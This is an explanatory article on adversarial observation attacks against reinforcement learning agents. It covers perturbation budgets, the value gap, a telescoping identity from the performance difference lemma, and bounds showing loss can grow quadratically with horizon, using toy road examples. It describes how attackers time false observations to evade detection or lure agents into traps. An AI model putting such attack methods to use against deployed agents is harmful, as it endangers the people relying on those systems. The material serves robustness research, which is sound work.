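# How Adversarial Observation Perturbations Reduce Return in Finite-Horizon Reinforcement Learning

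## What is an observation attack, and what is the value gap?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns from rewards how to act. At each step, the agent receives an observation of its surroundings, picks an action and receives a number, the reward. Training produces a policy, a rule that turns observations into actions. In an observation attack, someone alters what the trained agent observes but leaves its surroundings, its policy and the way rewards are assigned unchanged. The agent then chooses actions based on the altered observations, and the reward it collects over the following steps may drop. The value gap is the average size of that drop.

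*Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) introduces the problem using the example of a car that plans its route from its GPS coordinates. The coordinates are wrong, so the car drives into a wall that it would have avoided with the right ones, even though nobody moved the wall or tampered with the steering.

The first attacks of this kind on trained agents targeted agents that played video games. In *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Network Policies*, Huang, Papernot and colleagues (2017) used three learning algorithms to train policies for four Atari games, then changed every frame slightly before the policy received it. In many cases, a change of 0.001 per pixel, on a brightness scale from 0 to 1, cut the score by half or more. Brightness in an ordinary 8-bit image moves in steps of about 0.004, so a change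 that small disappears when the frame is saved in that format.

### States, rewards and values

The standard model of a reinforcement learning task is the Markov decision process. It has a set of states, a set of actions, a reward for each action in each state, and transition probabilities, which give the chance of moving to each next state. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action. With a finite horizon, the process runs for H steps, numbered 0 to H−1. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action a in each state s. A deterministic policy always chooses the same action in a given state.

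The return of a run is the sum of its rewards, with the reward at step t multiplied by γ^t. The discount γ is at most 1, and a value below 1 makes later rewards count for less. *Reinforcement Learning* (Agarwal, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) gives a navigation example in which the agent earns 1 on reaching its goal and nothing before, so a goal d steps away is worth γ^d. With γ = 0.9, a goal ten steps away is worth 0.35. If a false position reading adds two steps to the route, the return drops to 0.28. With γ = 1, the same detour doesn't change the return unless it delays arrival past the last step, which reduces the return to 0.

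Now consider a road with three lanes and a wall along each edge. The car drives for H = 4 steps with γ = 1. At each step it steers one lane left, goes straight or steers one lane right, and it earns 1 if it is still on the road afterwards. If it hits a wall, it earns 0 for that step and every later one. The policy steers right in the left lane, goes straight in the middle lane and steers left in the right lane.

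The value V_t(s) is the expected return from step t to the end when the agent is in state s at step t and follows its policy:

V_t(s) = E[ r_t + γ·r_{t+1} + … + γ^(H−1−t)·r_{H−1} | s_t = s ]

Here r_t is the reward at step t, E is the average over the randomness in the process and the policy, and V_H is 0 because no reward remains to be earned. On the three-lane road V_t is 4 − t in every lane, since this policy never crashes. V needs the index t because the same lane can have a different value at each step. The left lane, for example, is worth 4 at the start and 1 at the last step. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (Chi, Chen and Wei, 2025) sets up the finite-horizon case in the same way, except that it counts steps from 1 to H and does not discount.

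The Q-value Q_t(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s at step t and following the policy afterwards. It lets one ask what a single odd action would cost if the agent behaved normally from then on. At step 1 of the road example, with three rewards still to come, the Q-values are these:

| True lane at step 1 | Steer left | Go straight | Steer right | Q-range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
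| Left | 0 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Middle | 3 | 3 | 3 | 0 |
| Right | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

The last column is the Q-range, the largest Q-value in a state minus the smallest. It is the most that the choice of action can change the expected return in that state at that step. In the middle lane it is zero, because a car that swerves once from the middle still has room to recover. In the outer lanes it falls from 3 at step 1 to 1 at the last step.

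### The attacker

In state s at step t, the attacker replaces the observation s with a false one, ν_t(s). The false observation must come from a perturbation set B(s), usually all points within a distance ε of the true state. For a position reading, ε might be ten metres, while for an Atari frame it limits how much any pixel can change. Without this kind of restriction the problem is trivial, because the attacker can often make the agent take any action by choosing a suitable observation.

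At each attacked step, the environment is in the true state s, but the attacker shows the agent ν_t(s). The agent draws its action from π(·|ν_t(s)), as it would if ν_t(s) were the true state. The environment then returns the reward for taking that action in s and transitions from s to the next state.

Zhang and colleagues named this model the state-adversarial Markov decision process. It adds the perturbation sets B(s) to an ordinary Markov decision process. They worked with an infinite horizon and an attacker who always shows the same false observation in the same state. With a finite horizon, the most harmful observation can depend on how many steps are left, so the attacker ν_t is indexed by time. Unlike ordinary sensor noise, which produces false readings with fixed probabilities, the attacker may pick the worst reading in the set every time.

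*Optimal Attack and Defense for Reinforcement Learning* (McMahan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes observation attacks from attacks on the true state, the agent's actions or its rewards by the point in each step at which the attacker intervenes. An observation attack leaves both the environment and the trained policy unchanged, whereas a change to the dynamics, such as a slicker road, alters the environment, and poisoned training data alter which policy the agent learns.

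Because ν_t(s) depends only on the true state and the step, the policy and the attacker merge into a single rule. The probability of action a in true state s at step t is

π^ν_t(a|s) = π(a|ν_t(s)).

This is the attacked policy. An observer who saw only the true states and the actions could not tell the attacked agent from one with a different and probably worse policy. Most of the theory relies on this equivalence, because it allows an attack to be studied by comparing two policies in the same environment, and many mathematical results about such comparisons already exist. Sun, Zheng and colleagues (2021) point out in *Who Is the Strongest Enemy?* that the equivalence also makes the problem smaller. A false Atari observation is a whole image, but its effect on the agent is a list of at most 18 action probabilities.

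However, the attacker can choose only among the agent's existing responses to observations in B(s), so it cannot make the agent follow an arbitrary policy. Suppose the attacker of the three-lane car can falsify the reading by at most one lane. When the car is in the left lane, the reading is then "left" or "middle", so the car steers right or goes straight. It never hits the wall, so no attack of this size reduces its return. If the attacker can falsify the reading by two lanes, the reading in the left lane can be "right", which makes the car steer into the wall.

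Two quantities describe what a false observation does at a single step. The first, total variation distance, measures how much the agent's behaviour changes. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the action probabilities on the true observation and those on the false one. If the probabilities for left, straight and right are 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 on the true observation and 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 on the false one, the distance is ½ × (0.3 + 0.1 + 0.2) = 0.3. The distance is 0 when the probabilities are identical and 1 when no action is possible under both observations. For a deterministic policy, it is always 0 or 1.

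The one-step loss measures how much the change matters:

one-step loss = V_t(s) − Σ_a π(a|ν_t(s))·Q_t(s,a)

The loss is the clean value of the true state minus the average clean Q-value of the actions the agent chooses on the false observation. If the car is in the left lane at step 1 but observes "right", it steers left, and the loss is 3 − 0 = 3. If the policy instead steers left half the time and goes straight otherwise when it observes "right", the average Q-value is 1.5, and the loss is 3 − 1.5 = 1.5.

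The total variation distance can be at its maximum of 1 while the one-step loss is 0. This happens when the car is in the middle lane and reads "right", so it steers left instead of going straight.

Zhang and colleagues built a three-state example in which the attacker makes the policy that is best without an attack choose the wrong action in every state and earn no reward. A policy that acts at random still earns some reward, because it ignores its observations and the attacker cannot affect it. They also proved that in some state-adversarial processes no single policy is best in every state, which complicates the search for an ideal defence. These results don't affect the study of one fixed policy, whose value is well defined with and without the attack.

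### Three ways to limit the attacker

A perturbation set limits the size of each falsification but not how often the attacker may falsify observations. Researchers have used three different budgets for how often the attacker may do so.

The most common limit applies to each step separately. Sun and colleagues let the attacker change the observation by up to ε at every step, regardless of how much it changed earlier observations. Huang and colleagues also used a per-step limit.

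In *Tactics of Adversarial Attack on Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents*, Lin, Hong and colleagues (2017) instead limit the number of attacked steps because, they argue, an attacker who strikes at every step is easier to detect. The attacker can strike at most Γ times and must choose when. In their example, the video game Pong, a false frame does no harm while the ball is far from the paddle, but it can make the agent miss when the ball is close. In the terms above, the Q-range is small when the ball is far away and large when it is close.

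The third option is a total budget over the episode. Kumar, Levine and Feizi (2021), in *Policy Smoothing for Provably Robust Reinforcement Learning*, require the square root of the sum of the squared perturbation sizes across all steps to be at most B. The attacker may spread this budget evenly or use it all at one critical step, and may decide how to use it as the episode unfolds. Wang, Moore and colleagues (2025), in *CAMP in the Odyssey*, use the same kind of budget for an attacker who minimises the discounted return over a fixed number of steps.

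Whether the attacker can crash the car depends on how the perturbations are limited. If the car starts in the middle lane, the attacker must falsify two observations in a row: first "right" in place of "middle", an error of one lane, then "right" in place of "left", an error of two. A per-step limit of two lanes permits this, but under a limit of one attacked step the attacker achieves nothing, because the car recovers from a single swerve. A total budget permits the attack only if it is at least √(1² + 2²), or about 2.24 lanes.

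A quoted budget therefore means little unless one knows which kind it is. An attacker who uses the full ε at each of 100 steps uses a total of 10ε by Kumar and colleagues' measure. An attacker with a total budget of 10ε could do the same, or could put the whole 10ε into one observation, which the per-step limit forbids. Under the last two kinds of budget, the attacker also has to keep track of what is left, so the agent's behaviour in a given true state depends on the remaining budget as well as on the step.

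### The value gap

The value gap is the expected return of the clean policy minus the expected return of the attacked policy, from the same starting state and over the same horizon:

value gap = V_0(s_0) − V^ν_0(s_0)

where V^ν_0 is the value of the attacked policy. If the start is random, one averages over it on both sides. For the car that starts in the middle lane and faces falsifications of up to two lanes, the clean return is 4. The attacked car earns 1 at step 0, hits the wall at step 1 and earns nothing more, so the gap is 3. With γ = 0.9 the clean return is 3.44, the attacked return is still 1, and the gap is 2.44.

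A particular attack can have a negative gap, because if the clean policy makes mistakes, a false observation may lead the agent to a better action. The worst-case attacker makes the expected return as low as the perturbation sets allow. Its gap is never negative as long as B(s) contains the true observation, since the attacker can always show the agent that observation.

Both terms of the gap are averages, and in most environments they can only be estimated by running the agent. If returns vary a lot from run to run, the difference between one clean run and one attacked run depends mostly on chance. Suppose the gap is 3 and both kinds of run have a standard deviation of 10. The difference between two independent runs then has a standard deviation of about 14, so the attacked agent will quite often get the higher return. Huang and colleagues averaged ten runs for each figure. With ten independent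 runs on each side, the standard deviation of the difference would fall to about 4.5, which is still larger than the gap.

Shared random seeds help. A seed fixes the sequence of random numbers that a simulator draws, so a clean and an attacked run with the same seed can face the same starting position and the same gusts of wind. *FlowCred* (2026), a paper on training text-to-video models, gives the variance of the average difference over M such pairs:

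(σ₁² + σ₂² − 2·cov) / M

Here σ₁² and σ₂² are the variances of the two returns, and cov is their covariance, which is positive when seeds that give a high return in one run tend to do so in the other. For independent runs, the covariance is zero. Pairing doesn't change the expected difference, but in the example above, a correlation of 0.9 between paired returns cuts the variance of a single difference from 200 to 20. Estimating the gap with a standard error of 1 therefore takes 20 pairs instead of 200.

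The saving depends on the two runs staying similar. *DC-Ada* (2026), which compares baseline and altered runs of robot teams, predicts positive covariance when the alteration is small and the trajectories remain similar. A successful observation attack tends to make the trajectories diverge. Once the actions differ, the car is at a different place on the road, and the same gust may affect it differently. *Luck Is Not Skill* (2026) also notes this limit for paired runs of language-model agents. Pairing therefore probably helps most with weak attacks, where the gap is small and hardest to detect.

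*Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes two agents with networks of different sizes, each sharing one global seed with its environment. Initializing the larger network uses more random numbers, so the agents begin from different starting states despite having the same seed. Using separate random number generators for the agent and the environment fixes this. An attack program that draws random numbers would cause the same problem, so it needs its own generator too.

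## How does one changed observation turn into lost return?

A false observation can change the agent's action. The new action may earn less immediately, and it may also lead to a state from which the agent earns less later. The one-step loss includes both effects. The expected sum of the discounted one-step losses along the attacked agent's path is exactly the value gap.

### A road with three steps

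Suppose a car drives for H = 3 steps with γ = 0.9 and has three actions. "Forward" earns 1. "Detour" earns 0 but keeps the car on the road. "Slip" earns 0 and puts the car in a ditch, where it earns nothing more. The clean policy always goes forward. The attacker can show the car a fake roadblock, which makes it take a detour, or a fake bend, which makes it slip.

The clean return is 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 = 2.71. For a car still on the road, V_0 = 2.71, V_1 = 1.9 and V_2 = 1. A detour at step 0 earns nothing at that step and 1.9 from step 1 onwards, so its discounted Q-value is 0.9 × 1.9 = 1.71. A slip always has a Q-value of 0.

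| Single attack | One-step loss | Discount γ^t | Lost return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detour at step 0 | 2.71 − 1.71 = 1.00 | 1 | 1.00 |
| Slip at step 0 | 2.71 − 0 = 2.71 | 1 | 2.71 |
| Slip at step 1 | 1.90 − 0 = 1.90 | 0.9 | 1.71 |
| Slip at step 2 | 1.00 − 0 = 1.00 | 0.81 | 0.81 |

The three slip losses sum to 5.23. But an attack can reduce the car's expected return by at most 2.71, because that return starts at 2.71 and can't fall below 0.

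The sum is too large because each of the three figures is the loss from a separate attack on a car that is still on the road. An attack at step 0 already removes the rewards at steps 1 and 2, so adding the other two figures counts the reward at step 1 twice and the reward at step 2 three times: 1 + 2 × 0.9 + 3 × 0.81 = 5.23. If the attacker shows the bend at all three steps, the car is in the ditch after the first. Every action there has a Q-value of 0, so the other two false observations reduce the return no further, and the total loss is 2.71.

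### The identity and its proof

The general statement is

value gap = E^ν[ Σ_t γ^t · ( V_t(s_t) − Σ_a π(a|ν_t(s_t))·Q_t(s_t,a) ) ]

where t runs from 0 to H−1. E^ν is the average over runs of the attacked agent, so the states s_t are the ones that this agent reaches. V and Q are the clean values, which assume that the agent sees true observations from then on.

The proof needs two facts. The value after the last step, V_H, is 0, and a Q-value is the expected immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state:

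Q_t(s,a) = E[ r_t + γ·V_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) | s_t = s, a_t = a ]

Write L_t for the one-step loss in state s_t. On an attacked run the action comes from π(·|ν_t(s_t)), so the average Q-value inside L_t is the expected reward plus the discounted clean value of wherever the attacked agent goes next:

L_t = V_t(s_t) − E^ν[ r_t + γ·V_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) | s_t ]

Multiplying by γ^t and averaging over attacked runs gives

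E^ν[γ^t·L_t] = E^ν[γ^t·V_t(s_t)] − E^ν[γ^(t+1)·V_{t+1}(s_{t+1})] − E^ν[γ^t·r_t]

Now add these equations for t = 0 to H−1. The second term for each step cancels the first term for the next step, so all the values in the middle disappear. Mathematicians call this a telescoping sum. What remains is

Σ_t E^ν[γ^t·L_t] = V_0(s_0) − γ^H·E^ν[V_H(s_H)] − E^ν[ Σ_t γ^t·r_t ]

The middle term is 0 because V_H is 0. The last term is the expected return of the attacked agent, V^ν_0(s_0). The right-hand side is therefore the value gap.

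*Semiparametric Off-Policy Inference for Optimal Policy Values under Possible Non-Uniqueness* (2025) carries out the same cancellation for an infinite-horizon process, stopping at some step m, which leaves a discounted value of the state at step m+1. This term goes to zero as m grows, but only because γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded. With a finite horizon there is no leftover term, so the identity also holds for γ = 1.

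If the attacker doesn't change the observation at step t, then ν_t(s_t) = s_t, and the average Q-value is Σ_a π(a|s_t)·Q_t(s_t,a), which is V_t(s_t) by definition, so the one-step loss is 0. It is 0 even if an earlier attack has left the agent in a bad state, because the earlier one-step loss already includes the return lost by reaching that state. The one-step loss is also 0 when a false observation doesn't change the action probabilities.

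Each term is also the expected return lost by extending the attack one more step. Let R_k be the expected return when the attacker falsifies the observations at steps 0 to k−1 and then leaves the agent alone, so R_0 is the clean return and R_H is the attacked return. Then R_t − R_{t+1} equals the expected discounted one-step loss at step t. *On the Robustness of Safe Reinforcement Learning under Observational Perturbations* (2022) makes the same comparison for an agent that incurs costs, such as a penalty for speeding. It defines the effect of falsifying one observation as the expected cost under a one-step attack minus the expected cost without the attack.

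The proof also holds for an attacker with memory, such as one who tracks a remaining budget or reacts to earlier events. This attacker changes which actions the agent takes, but the expected result of a given action in a given state stays the same, so the cancellation still works.

Some agents carry an internal state, or memory, from one observation to the next. *CIVA* (2026), which presents an attack on such agents, notes that their memory smooths out noise confined to single frames. But the memory can also carry a false observation forward, so the agent may act differently at a later step even though that step's observation is true. To keep the identity exact, we have to treat the memory as part of the state and attribute the effects of both the altered action and the altered memory to the attacked step.

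The identity also holds for a team of agents if a is the team's joint action. Losses at different steps still add up exactly, but the effects of several false observations within one step may not. *Vulnerability Analysis for Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Zhu, Jiang and Kong, 2026) defines a term for this discrepancy as the change in expected safety cost when several agents' actions change together, minus the sum of the changes when each agent's action changes alone. For example, either of two cars in neighbouring lanes can swerve towards the other's lane without harm if the other holds its course, but they collide if both swerve.

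### The performance difference lemma and the mirror form

The identity is a special case of the performance difference lemma, which Kakade and Langford (2002) proved in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* while studying how to improve a policy safely. An action's advantage is its Q-value minus the state's value, both under the old policy. For an infinite horizon, the new policy's expected return minus the old one's equals 1/(1−γ) times the average advantage of the new policy's actions in the states it visits. The average weights step t in proportion to γ^t, and 1/(1−γ) is the sum of γ^t over all steps. Over H steps, the sum is (1−γ^H)/(1−γ), or H if γ = 1.

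For two policies π and π′ and a finite horizon, the lemma reads

V^{π′}_0(s_0) − V^π_0(s_0) = E^{π′}[ Σ_t γ^t · Σ_a π′_t(a|s_t)·( Q^π_t(s_t,a) − V^π_t(s_t) ) ]

Taking the attacked policy as π′ and reversing the sign gives the identity above. *Policy Optimization via Adv2* (2023) states that versions for fixed-length episodes are common in the literature, and adds one that starts at an arbitrary step. This version also gives the remaining gap when an attack begins partway through an episode.

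*When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?* (Viano, Moulin and colleagues, 2026) traces the lemma back further, to Howard's 1960 work. It uses the finite-horizon version for imitation learning, where a program learns by copying an expert. An imperfect copy is much like an attacked agent, since it follows an expert's policy but sometimes picks the wrong action.

The lemma holds for any two policies, so one can also swap their roles. With the clean policy as π′ and the attacked policy as π, it becomes the mirror form:

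value gap = E^π[ Σ_t γ^t · Σ_a ( π(a|s_t) − π(a|ν_t(s_t)) )·Q^ν_t(s_t,a) ]

E^π is the average over clean runs. Q^ν_t(s,a) is the expected return from taking action a in state s at step t and remaining under attack afterwards. *Neural PPO-Clip Attains Global Optimality* (2021) writes the lemma this way, with states from an optimal policy and Q-values from a worse one. It also shows that subtracting the state's value from every Q-value doesn't change the result, because the differences between the two policies' action probabilities sum to zero.

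Suppose again that the attacker always shows the bend on the three-step road. An agent that remains under this attack earns 0 from any state. The attacked Q-value of "forward" is therefore 1, the reward for that step, and the attacked Q-value of "slip" is 0. The next table compares the two valid calculations with an incorrect one that uses only clean quantities.

| Step | Identity: attacked states, clean Q | Mirror form: clean states, attacked Q | Wrong: clean states, clean Q |
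|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.71 | 1.00 | 2.71 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.90 | 1.71 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| Total | 2.71 | 2.71 | 5.23 |

The identity assigns the whole loss to the step where the car leaves the road, while the mirror form assigns each missing reward to the step where the clean car would have earned it. The last column mixes the two and totals the 5.23 given earlier.

The calculation from clean quantities is wrong, but its error is small for weak attacks. Kakade and Langford showed that if a policy follows a new rule with a small probability α and the old rule otherwise, calculating the change in return from the states the old policy visits gives an error of at most order α². If the attacker shows the bend at each step with a probability of 1%, the true gap is 0.0520 and the calculation from clean quantities gives 0.0523. At 50%, the true gap is 1.88 and the calculation gives 2.62.

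Which form is more useful depends on what one knows. The identity uses clean Q-values, which are the same for every attacker, but to find out which states the agent reaches, one has to run each attack or know enough about the environment to simulate it. The mirror form uses states that can be taken from recordings of normal operation, but its Q-values change with every attacker. If one knows the transition probabilities, one can compute these Q-values for a fixed attacker by working backwards from the last step, using Zhang and colleagues' equations for values under attack.

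The same choice exists in imitation learning. Viano and colleagues use the expert's Q-values in the states the learner reaches, so they need an expert they can query in those states. Behavioural cloning, in which the learner only copies recordings of the expert, belongs to a family of methods that *Of Moments and Matching* (2021) calls "off-Q". These methods correspond to the mirror form and need only the states the expert visits.

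### When an attack raises the return

If the clean policy is optimal, no term in the identity can be negative, because the value of a state is then the largest Q-value available there, and no average of Q-values can exceed it. *Frequency-Uniform Log-Regret Reinforcement Learning for Diffusions* (2026) uses this case, in which the gap between the optimal policy and any other is a sum of nonnegative losses.

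Trained agents are rarely optimal, so an attack can sometimes raise their return. Suppose the car on the three-step road has learned to take a needless detour at step 0 and then go forward twice. Its clean return is 0.9 + 0.81 = 1.71. If an attacker shows it an observation at step 0 that makes it go forward instead, the return rises to 2.71. The one-step loss is then negative, 1.71 − 2.71 = −1.

Negative terms can offset positive ones. If the attacker makes this car go forward at step 0 and slip at step 1, the terms are −1 and 0.9 × 1.9 = 1.71, so the value gap is 0.71. This matches the returns, since the attacked car earns 1 instead of 1.71. Dropping the negative terms can only increase the sum, so the positive terms alone give an upper bound on the gap.

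Even the worst-case attacker may accept a negative term. Suppose γ = 1 and an agent takes a safe route worth 5, although a bridge would be worth 6. The attacker can't harm the agent on the safe route, but one false reading on the bridge makes it fall and earn nothing. Luring the agent onto the bridge has a one-step loss of −1 and the fall has a loss of 6, so the gap is 5. An attacker who only tries to spoil the current action, which Sun and colleagues call "myopic", would never send this agent to the bridge. They contrast such attackers with one who leads the agent into a trap.

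### Why a learned Q-function can't simply stand in

The identity requires the true clean Q-values, which nobody knows exactly for a game or a robot. Many agents contain a neural network that estimates Q-values, but putting these estimates into the formula generally does not give the value gap.

Write Q̂_t for the estimate and V̂_t(s) for its average over the clean policy's actions in state s, with V̂_H = 0. The proof relied on each Q-value being equal to the expected reward plus the discounted value of the next state. An estimate satisfies this only approximately. The discrepancy on a given step is the Bellman residual:

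δ_t = r_t + γ·V̂_{t+1}(s_{t+1}) − Q̂_t(s_t,a_t)

With the estimates in place of the true values, the sum over an attacked run telescopes to

V̂_0(s_0) − V^ν_0(s_0) + E^ν[ Σ_t γ^t·δ_t ]

This expression has two faults. It contains the residuals from the attacked run, and it starts from the estimated clean value V̂_0(s_0) instead of the true one. *On the Convergence of Policy Mirror Descent with Temporal Difference Evaluation* (2025) proves a version of the lemma that covers the second fault: the true value of a policy minus an arbitrary estimate of it equals the discounted sum of the expected residuals in the states that the policy visits. Applied to clean runs over H steps, this gives the total error:

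estimated gap − value gap = E^ν[ Σ_t γ^t·δ_t ] − E^π[ Σ_t γ^t·δ_t ]

The error in the estimated loss is the difference between the residuals that build up with and without an attack. An estimate can be perfect on everything the clean agent does and still be badly wrong about an attack. Suppose a network's estimates for the three-step road are exact except for a slip at step 0, which it rates at 2.00 instead of 0. The mistake would not show up in any clean run, because the clean car never slips. If the attacker shows the bend at step 0, the estimated loss is 2.71 − 2.00 = 0.71, while the true loss is 2.71. The residual on the attacked run is 0 − 2.00 = −2.00, which accounts for the whole difference.

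*A Primal-Dual-Critic Algorithm for Offline Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2023) gives a version of the lemma that replaces the Q-values of one of the two policies with an arbitrary function f. It reduces to the ordinary lemma when f is the true Q-function.

If every estimate is within e of the true Q-value, the error at one step is at most 2e times the total variation distance between the clean and the attacked action probabilities. The total error is at most the discounted sum of these bounds. On the three-step road with a different action at every step, that sum is 2 × 2.71 × e, so with estimates accurate to within 0.2, the calculated gap could be off by up to 1.08. Kakade and Langford quote a similar guarantee for a policy that picks the action that looks best under approximate state values. If those values are off by at most ε, the new policy is worse than the old one by at most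 2γε/(1−γ), or 18ε for γ = 0.9. Overestimating every action in a state by the same amount does not affect the identity, which depends only on differences between Q-values.

Learned Q-functions also tend to estimate something slightly different from the Q-values in the identity. Many don't take the current step as input, so they give a single value for "on the road", where the true value is 2.71, 1.9 or 1 depending on the step. A deep Q-network, the type of agent that learned to play Atari games, estimates the Q-values of the best possible policy, which match those of the agent's own policy only if it has learned to play perfectly.

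The attacker in *CIVA* can't compute how a change in pixels affects the reward because it has no gradient through the environment, so it optimises substitutes such as the victim's own value estimates. An attacker who searches for the action with the lowest estimated Q-value will tend to find one whose estimate is too low, and so will probably overestimate the damage. Zhang and colleagues found that the Q-function from training was often a poor or impractical guide for attacks, and designed two attacks that don't use it.

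With a simulator that can restart from any state, one can estimate the true Q-values without a network. Kakade and Langford describe one such procedure, which stops a run at a random step, takes an action uniformly at random, follows the old policy from there and records the return. The number of runs needed for a given accuracy grows with the square of the number of actions, which is a factor of 324 for an Atari game with 18 actions. Someone who knows both the clean and the attacked action probabilities can avoid this factor by drawing one action from each distribution, restarting from the same state for each action and comparing the returns.

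Ordinary clean and attacked runs are enough to measure the total gap in return, so the restarts are worth the extra effort only to find the steps where the agent lost reward.

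## How fast can the loss grow when every step is attacked?

At worst, the loss grows with the square of the number of steps. An agent that runs for twice as long takes twice as many actions under attack, and each wrong action can lower about twice as many later rewards. Whether the loss grows this fast depends on how well the agent recovers from a wrong action.

### Distance times range

The identity gives the value gap exactly, but only if one knows which states the attacked agent reaches. One can do without this knowledge by limiting the one-step loss in every state. The clean value V_t(s) is the average Q-value under the clean action probabilities, so

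one-step loss = Σ_a ( π(a|s) − π(a|ν_t(s)) )·Q_t(s,a)

A false observation moves probability from some actions to others, and the total amount that moves is the total variation distance. The costliest move is from the action with the highest Q-value to the one with the lowest, which costs the Q-range per unit of probability. Therefore

one-step loss ≤ total variation distance × Q-range

In the earlier example, a false observation changes the probabilities of steering left, going straight and steering right from 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1 to 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, a distance of 0.3. If the Q-values of the three actions are 3, 3 and 0, the Q-range is 3 and the loss is at most 0.9. The actual loss is 2.7 − 2.1 = 0.6, because a third of the probability removed from steering left moves to going straight, which has the same Q-value.

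Now suppose that every reward lies between 0 and 1 and that γ = 1. At step t the agent has H − t rewards left to earn, so no Q-range can exceed H − t. Let δ be an upper limit on the total variation distance that holds for every state, every step and every allowed false observation. The one-step loss at step t is then at most δ(H − t), and adding these up gives

value gap ≤ δ·( H + (H−1) + … + 1 ) = δ·H(H+1)/2

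For H = 100 and δ = 0.01, the bound is 50.5, about half of the largest possible return.

Discounting makes the bound smaller. The Q-range at step t is then at most (1−γ^(H−t))/(1−γ), and the sum becomes

value gap ≤ δ·[ (1−γ^H)/(1−γ) − H·γ^H ] / (1−γ)

With γ = 0.99 and the same H and δ, this is 26.8, while the largest possible return is 63.4.

### A second proof

One can also derive δH(H+1)/2 from the probability that the attacked run has departed from the clean one. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (2015) uses the fact that if the total variation distance between two distributions is at most α, one can draw from both in such a way that the two draws are equal with probability at least 1 − α. In the steering example, the probabilities overlap by 0.4 for left, 0.2 for straight and 0.1 for right, so the two draws can be equal with probability 0.7, which is 1 minus the distance of 0.3.

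Imagine a clean car and an attacked car that start together, draw their actions in this way and face the same gusts of wind. They stay in the same state until they first choose different actions. At each step before that, the chance of a different choice is at most δ. By the time both have chosen their actions at step t, they have made t + 1 choices, so the chance that they have parted is at most

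1 − (1−δ)^(t+1) ≤ (t+1)·δ

The rewards at step t can differ only if the cars have parted, and then by at most 1. The expected loss at step t is therefore at most (t+1)δ, and summing over all the steps gives δH(H+1)/2 again. The first proof reached this total by counting the later rewards that each choice could affect, rather than the choices that could affect each reward.

If we keep the exact probability instead of replacing it with (t+1)δ, we get a better bound:

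value gap ≤ H − (1−δ)·( 1 − (1−δ)^H ) / δ

For H = 100 and δ = 0.01 this is 37.2, and it never exceeds H. The simpler bound becomes vacuous when δ is larger than 2/(H+1), or about 0.02 for 100 steps, because it then exceeds H.

### When the loss reaches the bound

A car earns 1 for each step forward on either of two roads. Without an attack, it always goes forward. Under attack, each false observation makes it swerve with probability 0.01. On the ditch road, a swerve earns 0 and puts the car in a ditch, where it earns nothing more. On the pothole road, a swerve earns 0 for that step, and the car then continues as before.

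| Steps H | Bound δH(H+1)/2 | Loss on the ditch road | Loss on the pothole road |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.55 | 0.53 | 0.1 |
| 100 | 50.5 | 37.2 | 1 |
| 1,000 | 5,005 | 901 | 10 |

On the ditch road, the car earns the reward at step t only if it has not swerved by then, which has probability 0.99^(t+1). Over 100 steps the expected return is 62.8, so the loss is 37.2. This equals the better bound from the second proof, so no bound that depends only on H and δ can be tighter. The simpler bound is 13.3 higher because its derivation uses the full Q-range of H − t at every step, even though a car already in the ditch can lose no more reward.

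The loss grows almost quadratically only while the car is unlikely to have swerved. On the ditch road, going from 10 steps to 100 multiplies the loss by 70. Over 1,000 steps, the car almost certainly ends up in the ditch, after collecting about 99 rewards on average, and each further step adds almost exactly 1 to the loss.

On the pothole road the loss after 100 steps is only 1, although the attacker changes the action probabilities by the same amount as on the ditch road. The Q-range is 1 at every step, so distance times range, summed over the steps, gives 100 × 0.01 × 1 = 1, the true loss. On the ditch road the Q-range is 100 at the first step. Someone who measures only how often an attack changes the agent's actions therefore can't distinguish a loss of 1 from a loss of 37.

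Most tasks are probably in between. If no Q-range exceeds k, the gap is at most δkH, which grows linearly with the number of steps. For example, if any single wrong action loses a car at most 5 units of reward and δ = 0.01, the car loses at most 5 units over 100 steps. This holds even if the attack continues while the car is recovering, because the sum includes the loss from each new wrong action.

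### The same growth in imitation learning

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, found the same growth for policies that copy an expert. If the copy picks the wrong action with probability ε in the states the expert visits, its return can fall short of the expert's by an amount of order εH². If the expert is a deterministic clean policy and the copy is the attacked policy, the probability that they choose different actions is the total variation distance between their action distributions.

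In imitation, ε is an average over the expert's whole run, whereas δ is a limit that holds at every step. This matters because mistakes can cluster at the beginning. Suppose a copy always swerves at the first of 100 steps but would never swerve at any later step on the expert's path. Its average error is 1%, yet on the ditch road it loses all 100 rewards. This loss equals εH² and is about twice the value of δH(H+1)/2 for δ = 0.01.

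*Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) explains the quadratic growth with a calculation that matches the ditch road example. The first mistake happens at step t with probability ε(1−ε)^(t−1), and a learner that never recovers misses the remaining H − t + 1 rewards. Summing over t gives a loss of order min{H, εH²}.

Recovery also separates fast from slow growth in imitation learning. Rajaraman, Han and colleagues (2021), in *Provably Breaking the Quadratic Error Compounding Barrier in Imitation Learning, Optimally*, consider a learner with N recordings of the expert in an environment with |S| states. In the hardest environments, the learner has a probability of about |S|/N per step of reaching a state where it has never seen the expert act. The chance that it has made a mistake by step t is then about |S|t/N, and the total loss is of order |S|H²/N. To do better, the learner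 has to recover from its mistakes. If it knows the transition probabilities, it can plan how to recover, and the loss grows only with H^(3/2).

As a remedy, Ross and Bagnell proposed two algorithms that gradually hand control from the expert to the learner over several episodes, so that the learner also trains in states that its own choices lead to. They tested the algorithms on a racing game and on Mario Bros. An agent under attack can't learn this way because its policy is fixed. It recovers only if that policy already handles the states the attack leads it into, and if the attacker lets it observe those states correctly.

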